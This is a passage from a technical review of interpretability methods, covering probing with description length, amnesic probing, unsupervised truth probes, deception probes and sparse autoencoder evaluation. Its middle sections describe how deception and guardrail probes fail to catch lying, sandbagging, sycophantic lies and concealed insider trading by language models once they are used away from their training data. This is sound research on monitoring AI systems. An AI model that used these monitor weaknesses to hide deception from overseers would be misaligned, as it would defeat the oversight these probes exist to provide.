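Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes into account how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost counts as well:

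description length = bits for the labels, given the probe + bits for the probe.

The total description length is short when a simple rule covers most of the data. Encoding a list of arbitrary tags takes a large probe, so the total is long even if the probe ends up accurate.

The code length can account for the probe's complexity in two ways. The variational code directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and weights that can be imprecise need fewer bits. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends Bob the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, they each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The online code is short if the probe learns well from few examples.

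On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 without any probe. On the word vectors alone, accuracy was lower on real tags (93.7%) than on random ones (96.3%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (163 kilobits against 267). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, and description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

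Description length also measures how hard a property is to extract, which is more useful than knowing only whether a probe can learn it. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. But a short code does not by itself show that the model learned the property. In another part-of-speech test, the code was 483 kilobits long with the word vectors alone, 273 after random layers and 209 after trained ones, so most of the saving from adding layers did not depend on training them.

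### What a network encodes without needing it

A property can be easy to extract and still play no part in the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that learn to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

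Probes then had to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, they reached 82.8% accuracy when the network was trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when it was trained on ordinary pairs, with chance at 50%. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so memorised verbs cannot explain this. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained that type of network from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%. Even then, networks trained only on the past tense encoded tense about as well as their comparison networks.

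Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so its presence was noise. A probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance, though smaller networks preserved less of this irrelevant information. The researchers conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, since a network can encode a property that its task doesn't require.

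### Erasing a property

A researcher can test whether a network uses a property by removing it and checking whether the network's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this for BERT's word predictions. They first trained a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads direction w, scaled to length 1, replacing each activation x with x − (w·x)w deletes the component of x along w. They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer.

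Deleting directions damages the model regardless of what they represent, so the control deletes an equal number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasing it | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
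| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm the network's performance. The network may have used the information in an earlier layer and then carried it along. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was not correlated with the damage done by erasing the property. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the phrase-start result alone refutes the assumption that a network uses whatever a probe can read.

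A second control restores the erased labels and retrains the output layer. For the 45 tags, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing tags accounted for most of the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too, which is unsurprising because it had deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them random deletion reduced accuracy more than targeted deletion. For the 45 tags, accuracy fell to 14.6% after targeted deletion and 4.9% after random deletion. By the method's own control, this result is no evidence that BERT uses the tags. The paper then tested mean projection, which deletes one direction per tag, found by subtracting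 the average activation for all other tags from the average for that tag. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after deleting 45 random directions. A related method, LEACE, also passed the control. The original conclusion about parts of speech therefore held, but only with a more precise way of erasing them.

These methods remove only information that a linear probe can read, so the network could still be using the property in another form. They may also remove information that is closely correlated with the property. If nouns in the data tend to come late in the sentence, removing information about whether a word is a noun also removes some information about its position.

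### A truth probe without labels

The probes so far learned from labels. Researchers who want to know whether a model believes what it says often lack reliable ones, especially on questions that people can't answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for truth by its logical structure instead. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe to give each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. For each question, the training loss is

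[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The probe is trained without labels, and the paper argued that few features other than truth were likely to meet these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can achieve zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The CCS loss for a question is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe assigns to "yes" and "no" being correct. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second becomes min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.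 For example, if h is 1 whenever a question mentions an animal, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 for every animal question and 0 for every other question, whatever the correct answers are.

This is non-identifiability, so a perfect score can't show that the probe found truth. The proof doesn't show that training will pick an irrelevant property, or that a linear probe can express one on a real model's activations. Which property training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally.

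Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS probes on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, the probe instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note, however, that these probes might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

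In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only when a text was about a company, and nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors. CCS also gave much the same predictions as a simple method that takes the main direction of difference between the "yes" and "no" activations and does not require logical consistency. The consistency condition therefore seems to have contributed little. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the correct answers.

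### Deception probes away from their training data

Labels keep a probe from learning the wrong feature, as CCS did, only to the extent that the labelled examples separate deception from everything that accompanies it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a popular method for training deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the start of a factual statement that is the same in both cases. A linear probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. In the original tests, this probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tasks such as concealing insider trading.

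On ten datasets of responses from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the standard version averaged 0.689. On one dataset, in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a lack of readable information does not explain the failure.

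Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and token choices. The choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the factual statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but a probe that detected some other effect of the instruction would also depend on the prompt. The percentages also depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma.

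The best single probe, selected on a small labelled sample, raised the average AUC by 0.032. Matching a probe to each dataset raised it by 0.108, but this is an upper bound because each match was chosen after seeing how all the probes scored on that dataset, so the gain includes some luck. The best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. In a fairer test on artificial data with known types of deception, the probe designed for a type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases. Matching seems to help, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect.

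*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for truth. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on, and generalised well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one type doesn't find it. But pushing activations along that direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one type improved them. The general direction may therefore be another property that a probe can read but the network doesn't use.

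The examples often give the probe a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper concedes that the lies shared a template, which may be all the probe detected. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested probes on cases where such shortcuts conflict with the truth. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and used "(13)", which breaks the format, as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, and a third had the model play a character with a false belief. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on simple facts, including answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

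These results depend partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play flat-earthers and medieval physicians, and labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by this definition, though someone who wants to detect lying within a role might prefer that probe.

Part of the problem is which directions a probe relies on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing lies and tested them on three other kinds of deception. They split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation, or principal components, and searched for the combination that transferred best. With 8 to 15 components, a probe trained on role-playing performed nearly as well as one trained on the new data.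 For reports that concealed insider trading, AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929. However, the search used labels from the new setting, and the components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations.

### Warning signs without new labels

Someone who deploys a deception probe usually has no labelled lies from the new setting, so the AUC there is unknown. Even a high AUC would not show that the probe is useful, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks examples, and a monitor has to flag them at a specific threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive cases. At a threshold meant for 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

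A threshold can also stop working without any change in ranking. If an update to the model raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same while more of the harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in probes for harmful requests. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

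Their remedy is to keep a set of prompts known to be harmless, run them through the updated model, and use the mean and spread of their scores to estimate how many would now trigger an alarm. This check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.898 ÷ 0.082, or about 11. A rule based on AUC flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a change, so its ratio can't exceed 1.02 and a pass is almost no evidence that the rate held steady. A general test for any change in the scores flagged slightly more of these cases than the estimate did, but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

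Testing a probe on harmless prompts can't show how many harmful ones it now misses. Shire and Kim also kept the prompts fixed and changed the model, whereas a deception probe more often has to work in new situations, where their figures may not hold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such shifts as a difficult problem even for probes Google developed to detect cyber misuse.

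Another test is to run a deception probe on honest text that looks deceptive. *Position* (2026) tried this with the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and often found high false-alarm rates, with probes reacting to harmless sarcasm and recitation. The test needs no examples of deception. Failing it is strong evidence that a probe responds to surface features, but passing it rules out only the features included in the test text.

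Retraining a probe with different random starting weights or slightly different prompts also takes little compute, and disagreement between the runs is a good reason to distrust the probe. In the "Banana" experiment, some CCS runs separated the two words and others did not, which is visible without labels. But when Alice's opinion was explicit, the runs agreed on the wrong property, so agreement is only weak evidence that a probe has found the right one.

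Some apparent warning signs can't be calculated without the missing labels. Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to a new setting (R² = 0.98) from the similarity between its direction and that of a probe trained for the new setting. But they needed labelled examples from that setting to train the second probe.

To avoid needing new labels, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each principal component and judge whether it would be useful elsewhere. For insider-trading reports, keeping the 19 components with the highest rating closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best combination. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it closed 25% of the gap and left the AUC at 0.662. The descriptions contain some information about what will transfer, but without labelled examples a user could not have known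 which result to expect.

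## Quality scores for sparse dictionaries

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels, so researchers judge its dictionary by indirect scores. These measure how well the dictionary rebuilds activations, how easily a language model can describe its latents, or how well researchers can use those latents to find and change information in the network. Experiments with known features and with partly random dictionaries have shown that a dictionary can get a lot wrong and still score almost as well.

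### What the scores measure

An SAE's encoder, f = ReLU(Wx + b), determines how strongly each latent is active. Its decoder rebuilds the activation x as x̂ = Vf + c, where each column of V is one latent's direction. In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k highest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK keeps k per activation on average, so some activations get more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

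Four of the usual scores need no judgement about meaning. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

L0 is the average number of active latents per input. A dead latent is one that almost never activates, for instance on fewer than one token in a million. The substitution loss is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x.

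The other three scores concern what the latents mean. The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity best separates, say, French text from other text, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. In causal editing, a researcher copies the strengths of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

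| Score | What a bad value reveals | What a good value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The dictionary misses much of the activation | Whether the latents that add up to x̂ match the network's features |
| L0 | Too many active latents to read, or so few that they have to mix features | Which number is right for this network |
| Dead latents | Part of the dictionary is unused | Whether the live latents mean anything |
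| Substitution loss | The reconstruction leaves out information the model uses | Whether each latent has a role of its own |
| Automated interpretability | The latent has no clear pattern, or the description misses it | Whether the latent stays silent on inputs that fit its description |
| Sparse probing | No single latent tracks the concept | Whether the best of many thousand latents fits by luck |
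| Causal editing | The latents can't change one fact without disturbing others | Whether the edit works through the network's own features |

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

The only way to check a dictionary directly is to make up the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to the closest latent direction was above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

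When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which most researchers would consider reasonably good, but it recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs converged on different solutions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input allows fewer of these alternatives.

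In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, so this score could not show which design recovered the most features. TopK recovered 43%, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activity, so training for reconstruction does little to make an SAE learn the rest.

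These features were statistically independent, unlike those in a real network. On another artificial benchmark, with correlated features, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 0.89 of the variance. The average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well with few latents without learning the right features, though artificial data can't show how often SAEs fail on real networks.

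### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the features, Korznikov and colleagues built negative controls. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions in which a part of the SAE was random:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent has a random direction that never changes. The SAE can learn only when to activate it.
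- **Frozen encoder.** What each latent responds to is random. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The best scores for sparse probing were 0.69 against 0.72, and for causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. Dead latents did not give the random versions away either, since they made up 1% of the dictionary at most. But no single version achieved all three of the best scores, as the results for BatchTopK show:

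| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's statement that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions were equal. The frozen decoder in the table also contained some information about real activations, because the researchers drew its directions to vary in the same way as those activations.

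The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version that scored 0.87 had an encoder that learned freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So the score drops when activation patterns are random, but it provides very little evidence about whether a latent's direction is right. It also can't show that the network learned the pattern, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often score similarly on trained networks and networks with random weights.

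Sparse probing has a problem similar to the dead salmon study's. The researcher chooses the best of tens of thousands of latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will correlate with any concept by chance. The scale for causal editing is misleading because the score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In the Llama 3 8B experiments, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of zero and sparse probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

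### How random is a nearly frozen dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible reason why the soft-frozen version does so well. After 5% of its training, a normal JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. According to the *lazy-training hypothesis*, an SAE gets most of its score by slightly adjusting nearly random directions and learning to combine them, rather than by discovering the network's features. This would fit the finding that SAEs trained from different random starts learn different latents. Korznikov and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

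They support this by calculating that, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly has no latent that points exactly at that feature.

But a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to have learned something about it. At the limit of 0.8, a direction can be written as

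0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

where the learned direction is any direction perpendicular to the starting one. The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If the learned part points at a feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The soft-frozen dictionary can thus be almost 30 times as well aligned with a feature as a random one, and it is misleading to call it random.

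When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the sparse probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The learned part can still have a length of 0.31, so the objection remains. The two fully frozen versions are the fairer test of randomness, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

The soft-frozen version equalled the trained SAE at editing, even though few if any of its latents could reach the 0.8 that counted as recovery in the artificial test. A researcher therefore can't tell from a good editing score whether the latents point at the network's features or only roughly towards them. The same problem applies to TopK, whose frozen versions also scored close to a trained one on real activations. The paper concludes that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real networks, but this doesn't follow, because it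 relies on the scores that the experiment called into question.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also have gaps that its description doesn't mention. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction h, with both directions of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is s + h. A dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

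- One latent has the direction s and the other has h. Both are active with strength 1, so the strengths add up to 2.
- The second latent has the direction (s + h)/√2 and is active with strength √2, or about 1.41. The first latent stays off.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours the second because it needs one active latent instead of two and so has a smaller penalty. The first latent still activates on "snake" and "seven", so it looks like a latent for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". This is called *feature absorption*, and it can occur whenever one feature appears only together with a more general one.

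The researchers found this case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Latent 6510 in one SAE identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is 1 only if a classifier catches every case and raises no false alarms.) It did not respond to "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

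The usual scores are unlikely to detect this. Suppose one word in ten starts with S and the latent fails to fire on 5% of those words. Then only about one in 180 of the words it doesn't fire on starts with S, and an interpretability test that samples 50 of them will include no S words about three-quarters of the time. Explained variance doesn't fall, and L0 improves.

To find absorption, Chanin and colleagues needed a labelled probe. They counted a case when the probe recognised a word's first letter, all the latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which the main latent is weakly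 active and others make up the difference. *SAEBench* (2025) describes many such cases. The method also stops working in later layers, once the model has moved the spelling information to another token. And it requires labels for the concept, which researchers have for first letters but usually not for concepts like deception, where a gap in a latent would matter much more.

### Hedging and the wrong sparsity setting

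Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that small dictionaries have a different problem. If there are too few latents for all the features, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose feature A is active on 25% of inputs and feature B on 5%, always together with A, and the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent points exactly at A, the average squared error is 0.050, all of it from the missing B. If its direction includes about a quarter as much of B as of A, the error falls to 0.038 (ignoring the bias terms), so the better-scoring latent is a mixture. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one, which is even harder to interpret. In these two cases, a stronger sparsity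 penalty doesn't help.

One test for *feature hedging* in real SAEs is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new ones now represent, their directions should lose those parts. The old directions shifted this way in every SAE tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by more than random directions would explain. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small.

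Allowing too few active latents has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5. Its squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at the same L0, which in this case would lead them to choose the incorrect dictionary.

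Setting L0 too high did less damage, because many latents were still correct. To detect when L0 is too low, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. Latents that mix in the same features become more alike, so the average rises. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, which was also about where sparse probing worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

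The curve is often nearly flat above that point, so it is better for ruling out a low setting than for finding the right one. Setting L0 correctly also does not guarantee success. The 50 features in this test were all perpendicular to each other, which makes them easy to separate. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features overlapped in 100 dimensions, and three of the four designs failed even with L0 set to the true value.

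### Latents that disappear under paraphrase

Raising the number of active latents can lower their sensitivity, at least in TopK SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a latent's sensitivity as how often it stays active on a paraphrase of a text that activates it. They measured sensitivity in SAEs they trained on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the number of latents that TopK keeps.

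For rare latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size changed it by less than 0.02. In the largest dictionaries, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 over the same range of k, so choosing k by reconstruction error would have meant choosing the setting where rare latents had the lowest average sensitivity.

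The cause is TopK's cutoff, which keeps the k strongest latents and switches off the rest. At k = 128, the gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was below 0.01 on 54% of inputs, compared with 10% at k = 32. When the gap is this small, a slight change in wording can reorder the latents. In one example, paraphrasing a sentence moved a latent from rank 128 to rank 155. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

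Huang and colleagues added a training term that takes the latents active on the original text and keeps them ranked above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used to develop the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction error hardly changed (0.880 to 0.888). Sensitivity rose only 1.7 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

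A drop in sensitivity isn't always a fault, because some rare latents track a particular word or construction that the paraphrase removes. The experimenters also tested the SAEs on activations averaged over a whole text, although the SAEs had learned to reconstruct activations of single tokens, so the exact figures may not apply to normal use. The test is still worth running because it takes little compute and needs no labels for the concepts. In this study, no other measurement distinguished SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction, sparsity and number of live latents.

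### Finding out what went wrong with a label

When a latent gets a low interpretability score, the latent may have no coherent meaning or the description may be poor. When it gets a high score, a language model has approved a description that a language model wrote. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to let people check this process and locate the failures. A user goes through three steps:

1. Compare latents with similar directions, to find pairs that split one concept arbitrarily.
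2. Compare the descriptions from three language models with the texts that activate the latent, and decide whether they fit.
3. If they don't, decide whether they missed a pattern in the spelling or the context, or whether the latent is simply noisy, with no pattern to describe.

The tool shows where the three descriptions agree and gives each one three scores. The first tests whether a model can use the description to tell which tokens activate the latent, the second tests the same for passages, and the third measures how similar in meaning the description is to the activating passages. A classifier then extends the user's judgements to the remaining latents.

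Three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and labelled 138 to 168 items by hand. In the first step, one of them found a latent that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that responded only to "state". The descriptions were accurate, but the first latent seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Arbitrary splits were rare, but 43% to 46% of the latents fell into the noisy category, depending on the expert.

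Kim and colleagues compared the experts with an automatic rule that used only the scores and the tool's default thresholds. On a reference set of 233 latents, the rule accepted 84% of the well-explained ones and 58% of the noisy ones. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.45, which would raise the probability that a latent is well explained from 50% to only 59%. The experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy latents, compared with 10% for the rule. But the experts were also stricter overall, accepting only 55% to 75% of the well-explained latents.

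The reference set is not ground truth. One of the paper's authors decided its labels after consulting a language model's labels, and most of the 233 latents were ones the tool had selected because they were hard to classify. A stricter threshold would also have let fewer noisy latents through. The classifier is the weakest part of DECODE. The experts' own labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference set, averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels the classifier added scored 0.23 to 0.29. The tool can therefore show which kind of failure is most common in a dictionary, but a user shouldn't rely on its label for a latent that no person has examined.

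### Whether interpretable latents are useful

Interpretability scores might predict how useful an SAE is, even if they don't prove that its latents are correct. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs for three language models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured usefulness by steering, which adds a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. A language model rated whether the answers expressed the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent.

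The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in those with several hundred active latents. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This greatly improved steering, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

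One explanation, suggested by the frozen dictionaries, is that an SAE can learn a good encoder and a bad decoder, or the reverse. Interpretability scores test when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, while steering uses the latent's direction, which comes from the decoder. A latent that is poor at changing answers could still be a good detector, but results on other tasks are also mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after negative results.

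### Which scores work as alarms

All seven scores are useful for rejecting a dictionary. Low explained variance, a large substitution loss or many dead latents are good reasons to retrain it. An interpretability score near 0.5 is a good reason not to use a latent's label. Two of the newer measurements are also useful for finding problems. A high average similarity between latents suggests that L0 is too low, and latents with low sensitivity to paraphrase are too unstable to monitor. L0 is a warning sign only when it is extremely high or low, because nobody knows the true value for a real network.

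None of these scores guarantees that the latents match the network's features. Explained variance is the weakest evidence, since in the artificial test it was the same whether an SAE had recovered 43% of the features or 7%. The interpretability score is better evidence about when a latent is active, provided the test includes inputs that fit the latent's description but don't activate it. Sparse probing and causal editing scores mean little without a random dictionary's scores for comparison.

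Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three frozen versions on the same data, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the gap between the new SAE and the frozen versions on each score separately. A large gap shows that the SAE has learned something that random directions or activation patterns don't provide, but this is evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Someone who wants to rely on a single latent, for example to detect deception, also has to use labelled examples to look for cases the latent misses, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

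## Reconstruction and confidence scores for methods that answer in words

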